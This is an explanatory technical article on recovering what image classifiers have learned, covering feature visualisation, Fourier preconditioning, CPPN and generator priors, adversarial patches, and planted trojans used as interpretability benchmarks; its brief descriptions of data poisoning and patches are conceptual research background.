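# Recovering what a vision network has learned: feature visualisation, adversarial patches and robust feature-level adversaries

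## The task: finding out what an image classifier responds to

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Many of the classifiers that researchers study were trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes such as bullfrog, ladle and piggy bank. Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores agree with the labels. Nobody specifies which visual patterns the network should use, and the finished weights are just numbers. If every lawn mower in the photographs stands on grass, a network that responds to mowers and one that responds only to mowers on grass will have the same test accuracy.

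Feature synthesis is one way to find out what an image classifier responds to. It uses optimisation to construct an image that produces a chosen response in the network, rather than searching a collection for one. Three families of methods work this way. Feature visualisation maximises the response of some part of the network. An adversarial patch is a small image region that makes the classifier output a chosen class, whatever picture surrounds it. A robust feature-level adversary is a patch or region that has the same effect but is produced by an image generator, so that it shows things a person can describe.

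*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) poses a strict version of the task. The investigator has the trained network, but does not know which feature to look for and has no images containing it. Suppose a fork anywhere in a picture pushes the network towards the answer "cicada". With no pictures of forks and no reason to suspect them, the investigator must produce an image that makes someone say "fork".

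### Units, scores and gradients

A unit is the smallest part of a network that these methods target. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, note that the word can mean either a single neuron or a channel of a convolutional layer. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, so its activation is a map of numbers.

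The last layer gives each class $c$ a score $S_c$, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Maximising a class's logit is different from maximising its probability, which also depends on the other logits. If three classes each have a logit of 2, each has a probability of one third. Lowering two of the logits to −2 raises the third class's probability to 96% without changing its logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised logits for this reason, and found the images less striking when they tried probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from logits, though they note that this may be because the softmax is harder to optimise through. Adversarial patch attacks still maximise the probability, because they need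 the target class to rank first.

Synthesis borrows its machinery from training. Training computes how the output would change with each weight and then adjusts the weights. Synthesis holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input $x$ in small steps of size $\eta$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $f$ is the activation of a unit, or a logit, and the procedure is gradient ascent. The problem is generally non-convex, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, so the procedure finds a local maximum, which may depend on the starting image.

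Unconstrained gradient ascent mostly produces noise that the network responds to very strongly. This effect appears to be related to adversarial examples, which *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first described and named. If a network correctly classifies a photograph of a panda, a carefully chosen change too small for a human eye to notice is enough to make it give a different answer. In the notation of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ between the original image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde{x}$ is very small. The space of possible images is so large that it contains many that activate a unit but look nothing like the training photographs.

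Every practical method therefore imposes a prior, meaning anything that makes some images more likely to come out than others. One of the simplest is a penalty on total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wrote for a grid of pixels as

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

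Each term compares a pixel with its neighbour to the right and its neighbour below. The sum is large for speckled images and small for smooth ones, so subtracting a multiple of $\mathcal{R}$ from the objective favours smoothness. Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes in their images with $\beta = 1$. Setting $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but made the images look washed out, because it penalised edges more heavily. No value of $\beta$ separates the outline of an object from noise, since both are differences between neighbouring pixels.

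A stronger prior is a generator, a network that turns a code, called its latent, into an image. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a design in which the generator is trained to increase the errors of a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. An investigator can then run gradient ascent on the latent instead of the pixels, which limits the search to images the generator can produce. "Latent" can also mean the activations at the generator's intermediate layers, and robust feature-level adversaries depend on altering those activations.

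Two other kinds of model come up later. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to images, so it can turn pure noise into an image (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). CLIP (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) encodes images and texts into one space, where the cosine similarity between an image and a text measures how well they match.

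### Why searching a dataset is not enough

The obvious alternative to synthesising images is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate a unit most. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) note in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* that the investigator may not know what data the network was trained on, and so may have no suitable collection. They add that even a suitable collection contains only a tiny fraction of the images that would activate the unit.

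That gap in coverage makes ranking photographs unsuitable for this task, because no ranking can bring a fork to the top if no photograph in the collection shows one. Casper and colleagues make the same point about every interpretability tool that works by analysing a dataset, and add that someone who already has the relevant images could often just look at how the network handles them. They also tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of a given picture that most affect the output, on pictures that contained the feature responsible for an error. Even with this advantage, most of them struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the feature.

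Nguyen and colleagues also object that a photograph which excites a neuron doesn't show which of its contents caused the response. If the photograph shows a lawn mower on grass, for example, we can't tell from it whether the grass contributes. If an image synthesised from scratch to excite the same neuron also contains grass, there is better reason to think that the grass matters, because gradient ascent changes the image to increase the neuron's response. Olah and colleagues make the same argument more generally, saying that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

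How far this holds depends on the prior. Nguyen and colleagues made their lawn mower image with a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, and a generator that has learned from pictures of mowers on lawns might add the lawn by itself. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from using no prior, which gives noisy images free of misleading correlations, to searching the dataset, which gives realistic images with all the correlations included. Learned generators are close to the dataset end. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, share the concern about generators and raise another that applies even without them. Grass may activate some of the same intermediate channels in many pictures of a bird, and ordinary activation maximisation does nothing to discourage grass from appearing in a visualisation of a unit that detects beaks. Grass in a synthesised image is therefore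 some evidence that grass matters to the classifier, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

Dataset search still has the advantage of yielding many different examples, including ones that excite the unit only moderately, whereas optimisation by default yields a single extreme example.

### Trojans and triggers

There is no known correct answer for what an ordinary learned feature responds to. If an image synthesised for "cicada" seems to show the tines of a fork, the investigator can test that hypothesis only by running more experiments on the same network.

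A trojan gives researchers a known answer to check against. It is a planted association that makes a network give a chosen wrong output when it sees a particular trigger, such as a patch, an object or a visual style. Researchers usually plant one by data poisoning. They insert the trigger into a small share of the training images, or pick out images that already contain it, then change those images' labels to the chosen class and train the network on the result. Trojans come from security research, where the worrying triggers are the ones people cannot see. Casper and colleagues used twelve visible triggers in their 2023 benchmark to test whether synthesised images would help people find them.

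A researcher who plants a trigger knows what it is, and can confirm that it works by adding it to new images and counting how often the network outputs the chosen class. If someone looks at a synthesised image and answers "fork", the researcher can check that answer against the planted trigger. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, where the organisers can judge whether an interpretation is causally correct because they know the triggers.

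Planting a trojan changes the network's weights, whereas an adversarial patch exploits weights that nobody has tampered with.

Planted trojans provide a known correct answer, but they are somewhat less realistic than accidental flaws. Poisoning tends to produce an unusually strong link between trigger and output, so a trojan may be much easier to find than a flaw that arose by accident. The competition report calls trojan discovery a basic sanity check and acknowledges that not all real bugs resemble trojans. Success on planted triggers is therefore a fairly weak guarantee that a tool will find real bugs. Failure is harder to interpret, and Casper and colleagues do not treat it as strong evidence against a tool because their results come from a dozen triggers and one survey format.

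### The three methods side by side

All three families use an optimiser to adjust numbers that determine an image. They differ in which numbers are adjusted, the goal of the optimisation, and the conditions under which it runs. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, adjust the pixels of a patch to maximise the log probability of a target class, averaged over background images, positions, rotations and sizes. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, keep nearly the same goal but adjust numbers inside an image generator instead. They write the goal as minimising a cross-entropy loss, which for a single target class is the negative of its log probability.

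| | Feature visualisation | Adversarial patch | Robust feature-level adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers the optimiser changes | Pixels, or other numbers that determine the whole image, such as a generator's latent | Pixels of a patch | Activations inside a generator; in a later variant, the generator's weights |
| Quantity it maximises | Activation of a unit, or a logit | Expected log probability of the target class | Expected log probability of the target class, minus penalties |
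| Feature tested inside other images? | No, the synthesised image is the whole input | Yes, at random positions in many images | Yes, across many source images |
| Prior | Anything from none, through smoothness penalties, to a trained generator | Weak: random transformations, often with a total variation penalty | Strong: a trained generator and a total variation penalty, with optional terms for realism and for not resembling the target class |

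The row on other images matters in practice because a visualisation of the bullfrog logit, with nothing else in the frame, can correctly show a bullfrog, which does not help anyone looking for an odd trigger. The patch methods optimise the feature against a chosen set of backgrounds, and the choice can change the result. In the feature-level experiments, the patches that made the classifier label bees as flies looked different from those that made it label traffic lights as flies.

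### Three standards of success

A synthesised image can succeed in three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The least demanding test is excitation, which requires only that the image produce the response. A program can check this by reading one number, and adversarial noise passes. Excitation is weak evidence that an image is useful to a person. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

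The task requires describability, meaning that a person can name what the image shows, but this is awkward to measure. In one common protocol, people see reference images that excite a unit strongly and others that excite it weakly, then choose which of two new images has the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly exciting images make it plain that the unit is not a corn detector. People can then choose correctly, even though what the unit does detect remains hard to put into words. The paper's control experiment replaces the strongly exciting images with uninformative ones. If the protocol measured only understanding of the feature, accuracy should then drop to chance, 50%. In Casper and colleagues' benchmark, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing gives 12.5%. This is closer to naming, but it is still easier than producing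 the word "fork" unprompted.

Excitation and describability pull against each other. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the conflict in a formula. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation that image $x$ produces. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close to $p$ as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while its average activation reaches a required level. The solution is

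$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of the pull towards high activation. At $\beta = 0$ the samples are ordinary photographs that reveal nothing about the unit. As $\beta$ grows, activation rises and the samples drift away from natural images. The formula is a clean statement of the trade-off, with the reservation that closeness to natural images only stands in for describability. A perfectly realistic photograph of a cluttered kitchen may leave a person with no idea which object matters.

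The most demanding standard is causal correctness, which requires that the feature a person names is the one that produces the response. An image can look plainly like a fork but excite the network because of a faint texture that nobody noticed. Casper and colleagues raised this doubt about their own feature-level patches, asking whether they worked because of their interpretable qualities or because of "hidden motifs". Geirhos and colleagues showed how misleading a visualisation can be by building a network with a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut.

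Descriptions based on real photographs need the same check. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats any such description as a hypothesis that may carry over the dataset's biases. To test it, a text-to-image model generates images of the named concept, and the researchers measure how reliably the unit responds to them. For one neuron, the strongly activating photographs suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Generated images of the first gave an activation rate of 0.98 and those of the second 0.26, so only the first description was kept. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images may reflect the text-to-image model's own training data. Pasting a photograph of the suspected object into other photographs avoids that problem. Neither test is necessary with a planted trigger, because the trigger is known to be the cause.

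## Feature visualisation by optimising an image directly

Researchers also call this method activation maximisation. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent to visualise the hidden layers of early unsupervised networks. Simonyan and colleagues, who credit them with the idea, applied it to ImageNet classifiers in 2013. Most of the work over the next few years went into making the images recognisable. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* combined the techniques that worked into one procedure, and much current work builds on it.

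Before the search starts, the investigator chooses a quantity $f$ to maximise, a set of numbers $z$ that determines the image $x(z)$, and some constraints. Gradient ascent then repeats the update

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\Big[f\big(\tau(x(z))\big) - \lambda R\big(x(z)\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is a penalty with weight $\lambda$, and $\tau$ is a small random shift, rotation or rescaling that changes at every step. If $z$ is just the pixels, $\lambda$ is zero and $\tau$ does nothing, this is plain gradient ascent on the image. The investigator usually runs the search several times, because different runs can end in different images.

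### Choosing what to maximise

| Objective | Quantity maximised | What the image should show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation of one channel at one position | The channel's feature at that position |
| Channel | Activation of one channel over all positions | The feature anywhere, often many copies of it |
| Layer ("DeepDream") | Sum of the squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer already responds to |
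| Logit | Score $S_c$ of a class | Evidence for the class |
| Probability | Softmax output $P_c$ | Evidence for the class, or against its rivals |

The difference between the last two rows comes from the gradient. The logarithm of the probability is $\log P_c = S_c - \log\sum_k e^{S_k}$, so

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial S_c} = 1-P_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial S_k} = -P_k \quad (k \neq c)$$

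Suppose the target class has probability 0.1 and one rival has 0.8. Raising the target's logit by a small amount increases the target's log-probability by about 0.9 times that amount, and lowering the rival's logit by the same amount increases it by about 0.8 times that amount. Gradient ascent on the log-probability will do both, so part of the resulting image may consist of patterns that lower the rival's logit and have nothing to do with the target.

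It is also plausible that logits give better images because the softmax is hard to optimise through. The gradient of $P_c$ with respect to $S_c$ is $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is about 0.001 when 1,000 classes are equally likely, so a search that starts from noise barely moves. Maximising $\log P_c$ removes that problem, but *Feature Visualization* reports that a trick of this kind did no better than the raw probabilities, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Olah and colleagues leave the question open, and add that maximising the probability is reasonable with a very strong prior, such as a trained generator.

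### Why unconstrained images fill with noise

Even with a carefully tuned step size, the image stays noisy. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects usually becomes visible, but high-frequency patterns (changes from one pixel to the next) still dominate.

Part of the cause is how networks shrink an image as they process it. A strided convolution does this by moving its filter several pixels at a time. In one dimension, a filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two of these windows, while pixel 4 lies in only one. If every filter weight is 1 and every output has a gradient of 1, the gradient at the input alternates between 2 and 1. This is the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, and it comes from how the windows overlap, not from what the filter detects. In two dimensions, the same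 overlap produces a checkerboard.

Pooling layers, which summarise each small block of activations as one number, have a similar effect. In max-pooling, that number is the largest in the block. Simonyan and colleagues show that the gradient then goes entirely to the position that held the maximum, and the other positions get zero. Neighbouring pixels can therefore receive very different gradients.

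*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) tentatively suggests another cause. Many first-layer filters detect edges, some coarse and some fine. Across photographs, the five coarsest edge filters had an average activation of 90 and the five finest had 5.4, probably because photographs contain much more energy at low frequencies. The connections that carry fine detail therefore need larger weights to influence the second layer. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these weights, so it magnifies fine changes to the image. This hypothesis is compatible with the checkerboard explanation, and neither accounts for the whole effect.

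### Penalties and random transformations

Early remedies acted on the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values from the objective, which discourages extreme values. Yosinski and colleagues alternated each gradient step with a clean-up step that could shrink all pixel values slightly, blur the image, or set to zero the pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. Nearly every pixel has some gradient, so faint patterns fill even the background around an object. The two zeroing methods are meant to remove these patterns, which blurring leaves in place.

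They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable images in different styles. They report that a viewer who sees the images from all four side by side can nearly always guess the class. That is encouraging, but they were looking for recognisable images when they chose the settings, and someone outside the project might have guessed less well.

Blurring and total variation both penalise high frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier coefficients $c_k$ give the strength of each wave. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on a penalty $w_k |c_k|^2$ multiplies $c_k$ by $1-2\eta w_k$. Blurring also multiplies each coefficient by a factor that shrinks as frequency rises, so blurring after every step amounts to a penalty whose weights $w_k$ grow with frequency. Like total variation, blurring weakens edges along with noise. A bilateral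 filter, which blurs less across strong edges, reduces the damage slightly.

Random transformations take a different approach. The search now has to find an image that excites the unit on average over many small shifts, rotations and changes of size. Consider a checkerboard of single pixels that works only in exact alignment with the network's strides. A shift of one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so what it gains in one step it tends to lose in another. An edge or an eye excites the unit in either position. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations help a lot, especially together with a frequency penalty. For most of its images the recipe at each step was:

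1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by up to 5%.
4. Rotate it by up to 5 degrees.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.

Priors range from none at all to searching a dataset, and frequency penalties and transformations are among the weaker ones. A smoothness penalty contains no information about forks or lawns, so any such structure in the image must have come mostly from the network. The images are also hard to interpret. Stronger priors make them clearer, but then we don't know which parts came from the prior.

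Zhou and colleagues make this trade-off more precise. Maximising $s(x)-\lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the activation, is the same as finding the single most probable image under the distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{-\lambda R(x)}\, e^{s(x)}$$

The first factor acts as a prior, so even a simple penalty affects what the resulting image looks like. The second problem is that the most probable image can be very atypical. If every pixel is independent Gaussian noise around mid-grey, the most probable image is a flat grey square, but almost no sample looks like it. Activation maximisation likewise returns the most probable image rather than a typical one, so it makes sense to read its output as an exaggeration of what excites a unit and to expect ordinary photographs that excite the unit to look different.

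### Changing the coordinates of the search

The largest technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* is probably its choice of $z$, which consists of rescaled Fourier coefficients rather than pixels. Optimising these coefficients is a form of preconditioning, which means changing the coordinates of an optimisation problem so that the steepest direction is more useful.

Write each Fourier coefficient as $c_k = a_k z_k$ with a fixed scale $a_k$, and let $g_k = \partial f/\partial c_k$. Gradient ascent on pixels changes $c_k$ by $\eta g_k$, because a suitably normalised Fourier transform only rotates the space of images. Gradient ascent on $z_k$ works differently. By the chain rule $z_k$ moves by $\eta a_k g_k$, and multiplying by $a_k$ again gives

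$$\Delta c_k = \eta\, a_k^2\, g_k$$

Suppose a coarse wave has gradient 1, a fine wave has gradient 5, and $\eta = 1$. When optimising pixels directly, the step is (1, 5), so the fine wave grows five times as fast as the coarse one. If the scales are 1 for the coarse wave and 0.1 for the fine one, the step becomes (1, 0.05), and the coarse wave grows twenty times as fast. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. With Adam, both $z_k$ move by about the same amount, so the fine wave grows about a tenth as fast as the coarse one.

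As long as no $a_k$ is zero, preconditioning leaves the set of optima unchanged, because every image remains reachable and the gradient with respect to $z$ vanishes exactly where the gradient with respect to $c$ does. It does change the search path, and therefore which of the many local optima the search approaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search had not converged. But with all other constraints switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the noise. They stopped after 2,560 steps, and the path strongly affects the result of a search that stops early.

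The scales come from photographs. Low frequencies carry most of the energy in natural images, so scales that fall with frequency make one unit of $z_k$ correspond to a typical amount of variation at every frequency. The rescaling is essential. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* credits the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise, but the algorithm it prints has no scale factors, and with all $a_k$ equal, plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on pixels. Its cleaner images more likely come from the random transformations, or from details that the printed algorithm omits. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) does include the scales, in the compact form

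$$x = \sigma\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot \kappa)\big)$$

where $\kappa$ holds scales that depend on frequency, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $\sigma$ squeezes pixel values into the range from 0 to 1. The purpose there is to get a readable picture of a class that an attacker has hidden inside another.

Colours need the same treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training set, used a Cholesky decomposition to factor the covariance matrix as $\Sigma = LL^\top$, and optimised $u$, where the pixel's colour is $Lu$. By the same chain-rule argument, a colour gradient $g$ now changes the pixel by $\eta\,\Sigma g$. If each channel has variance 1 and each pair has correlation 0.9, a gradient with only a red component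 changes the pixel in proportion to (1, 0.9, 0.9), which mostly makes it brighter. Saturated colours can still form, but only if the gradient keeps pointing towards them.

Some later methods look similar but do shrink the set of possible images. Magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO, holds the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves' crests fall. The optimiser therefore cannot produce an image with too much fine detail, but the results can still be confusing. Zhou and colleagues had four people rate sets of images for 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model, on a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared concept. MACO averaged 1.92, against 2.92 for their own method, which draws samples from a diffusion model. The ratings measure only how clear the concept was, so a highly rated set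 of images could still convey the wrong one.

### One unit, several images

A single optimisation run may show only one of several ways to excite a unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel that is better described as responding to fur texture than to the tops of dogs' heads. One image for the channel shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests dogs' heads, but further images, made to differ from each other, include some without eyes and one with upward curves. Dataset examples broadly fit the fur description, and include a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

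To get such variety, Olah and colleagues optimise a batch of images together and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in layer $n$ is active at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i]\cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are positions. They then write each image's matrix out as one long vector and scale it to length 1. If $v_a$ is the result for image $a$, the dot product $v_a \cdot v_b$ is the cosine similarity of images $a$ and $b$, and the diversity term is minus the sum over all pairs:

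$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} v_a \cdot v_b$$

The search maximises this diversity term together with the activation. Because the Gram matrix sums over positions, moving the same eye to another corner barely increases the term, so the images have to differ in texture or content. However, maximising diversity can also add irrelevant details, and it may vary the images in unnatural ways, for example by blending kinds of ball that a person would want to see separately.

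Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, used the differences between images to quantify which changes a unit is invariant to. Low and intermediate layers of ResNet-50 were far less tolerant of changes in phase than those of VGG-19, an older network trained on the same task.

The images that excite a single channel sometimes have nothing in common that a person could name. One channel in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and cars. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that responds to both dogs' faces and flowers, although the nine photographs that excite it most all show dogs' faces. The synthesised images partly reveal the flowers, which someone looking only at those photographs would have missed. A planted trigger is likely to raise the same difficulty. If a network classifies both cicadas and forks as "cicada", two unrelated objects raise the same logit, and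 a single synthesised image may show only the insect.

### What researchers now maximise

Channels that mix cats with cars are an awkward target, and much of the work since 2025 has kept the optimiser and changed the target. The usual explanation for the mixing is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image. The list is usually longer than the layer is wide. Each number, or latent, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and ideally to one concept. To visualise latent $k$, the investigator maximises

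$$f(x) = \big[\Psi(A(x))\big]_k$$

where $A(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $\Psi$ is the autoencoder's encoder. The gradient passes back through the encoder and then through the network to the image.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder with 6,144 latents on three vision models at once, then used MACO to synthesise an image for the same latent in each model. Simple patterns such as curves came out much larger in DINOv2 than in the other two. A latent that responds to brown grass in photographs produced images with birds for some of the models, which Thasarathan and colleagues take as a sign that animals also influence the latent. MACO uses no trained generator, so the birds must come from the network, but they may appear only because birds and grass excite some of the same earlier channels.

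The results are easier to interpret when a second experiment tests the same latent. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) optimised pixels with a smoothness penalty and random transformations, and produced a clear image of a golf ball for a latent in a small ten-class classifier. The image alone is weak evidence, because Flovik had picked the latent for being active on photographs of golf balls. Flovik then suppressed individual latents by editing the network's final weights. Suppressing the one for "church" brought accuracy on churches close to zero and left accuracy on the other classes mostly unchanged. This shows that the latent matters for the class, but not that every detail in a synthesised image does.

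The method has also spread beyond photographs of everyday objects. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to autoencoder latents from microscope images of neurons, and some of the results resemble mitochondria clustered around a nucleus. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) uses it in the traditional way, producing eight images for each filter of a network that counts bacterial colonies. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of the neurons that contributed to one particular prediction. *ADAPT* (2026) applies the objective to language models and searches for a prompt instead of an image.

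*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) describes an unusual test of feature visualisation on TRIBE v2, a model that predicts a person's brain activity from what they see. Neuroscientists already know roughly what many brain regions respond to, so the optimised images can be checked against that knowledge. Bladon and Bent optimised an image's Fourier coefficients to maximise the predicted activity of each of seven regions, with five random starts per region. Targeting one region alone tended to raise the predictions for its neighbours, so they subtracted the average prediction for the rest of the cortex from the objective. They avoided trained image generators, which could have produced a face on their own.

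Images optimised for the face region showed eyes, noses and jaws, and those for the motion region showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Those for the region for places and buildings showed parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to call scenes and from which someone would be unlikely to guess what the region responds to. One of the five face images in their main figure is a substitute, the clearest face the method produced. Even the successful images are exaggerations. The best face image had a predicted response of 0.339 in the face region, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. When they allowed colour as well as grey, the response stayed about the same but fine adversarial texture returned.

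VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of reference photographs instead of maximising activation. It records how strongly each intermediate channel responds across a set of photographs, such as those that most excite a neuron. It then optimises an image so that its activations follow a similar distribution, giving more weight to the channels that matter for the neuron. People in their user study found the results easier to understand. But the method needs suitable photographs, and an investigator may have none of the relevant object, such as a fork.

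## Feature visualisation through an image generator

An optimiser that adjusts pixels or rescaled Fourier coefficients can reach every possible image. If it instead works through a second network that draws the image, it can reach only the images that network can draw. The second network can be a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which starts with random weights and has not been trained on photographs. The optimiser adjusts those weights, and the CPPN favours smooth, coherent patterns of any kind. The second network can also be a generator trained on photographs, whose weights stay fixed while the optimiser adjusts its input code. A trained generator favours things that occur in photographs, so its images are easier to recognise, but a fork in one of them might have come from the generator rather than the network being studied.

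### Optimising the weights of a CPPN

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains how to use a CPPN for feature visualisation. The CPPN takes the position $(x, y)$ of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour $(r, g, b)$. Running it on a whole grid of positions gives an image at any resolution. The classifier computes the activation $f$ from this image, and backpropagation then runs from the activation to each pixel's colour, and from the colours to the CPPN's weights $\theta$. If $C_\theta(p)$ is the colour at position $p$, the gradient is

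$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = \sum_p \left(\frac{\partial C_\theta(p)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial C_\theta(p)}$$

This sum removes a lot of noise. Two neighbouring pixels have almost the same position, so a change in the weights affects their colours in almost the same way. Suppose a strided convolution makes the gradient alternate between 2 and 1 from pixel to pixel. The average of 1.5 adds up over the image, while the alternating part of plus or minus 0.5 almost cancels.

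The design of the CPPN also restricts the image. *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez, 2019) describes a common version with eight layers of 24 filters, each followed by smooth functions based on the arctangent. No layer combines information from neighbouring pixels, so the image is smooth only because neighbouring coordinates are close together and the functions are smooth. Coordinates in the paper's experiments run from $-\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{3}$ across 224 pixels, which puts neighbours about 0.016 apart. To go from black to white between two neighbours, the output would have to change by more than 60 per unit of distance, which takes large weights. The network also has fewer than 9,000 weights, compared with 150,528 colour values in the image, so it cannot produce most images, whatever its weights.

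However, this CPPN loses detail. When Tesfaldet and colleagues fitted it to existing pictures, it lost the texture of a cat's fur, smeared a tiger's, and left out a patch of a honeycomb lattice. Their own version outputs a small set of Fourier coefficients at each position, so a region with constant output becomes a repeating texture rather than a flat colour. This cut the average reconstruction error by about a third, although in a separate texture experiment it sometimes produced visible tiling. They did not visualise any units, but a CPPN would probably do badly on a channel that responds to fur.

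*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that deeper CPPNs produce finer detail and that the activation functions strongly influence the style. Major patterns appear before details because each weight affects the whole image. Neither the depth nor the activation functions give the CPPN any information about objects, so if its image shows a handle and four tines, that arrangement almost certainly comes from the classifier. Casper and colleagues included CPPN images in their tests on planted triggers.

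### Optimising the code of a trained generator

Nguyen and colleagues used a generator $G$ from earlier work by two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox. $G$ reconstructs a photograph from its activations at a chosen layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained it to produce images that are close to the original in both pixels and CaffeNet features, and that a discriminator cannot tell from real photographs.

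To visualise a unit with activation $f$, they kept both networks fixed and searched for the code

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \Big[ f\big(G(y)\big) - 0.005\,\|y\| \Big]$$

The penalty keeps the code small. The method also clips each number in the code to the range from 0 to $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is that number's standard deviation across codes computed from real photographs. The lower limit is 0 because activations at these layers are never negative. Clipping improved the images substantially. It was needed because $G$'s training did not specify which codes are likely, so an unrestricted search can reach codes that no photograph would produce.

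The chain rule shows why the noise disappears. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the code, leaving out the penalty, changes the image by approximately

$$\Delta x = \eta\, J J^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Any part of the gradient that $G$ cannot produce has no effect on the code. A checkerboard of single pixels may excite the unit strongly, but $J^\top$ maps it to zero if no small change to the code produces any component of it.

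Nguyen and colleagues compared generators built on two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Codes from the convolutional layers typically produced the same fragment repeatedly, while codes from the fully connected layers produced coherent objects. The first fully connected layer, fc6, gave the best results. They suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search adjusts each area independently and nothing determines how many robins, for example, the picture should contain. Every number in an fc6 code can affect the whole image. Convolutional codes are also much longer, which may make them harder to optimise. They are still the better choice for reconstructing an existing photograph, because a code computed from a photograph already has consistent values across the image, whereas in visualisation the search has to create that consistency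 from scratch.

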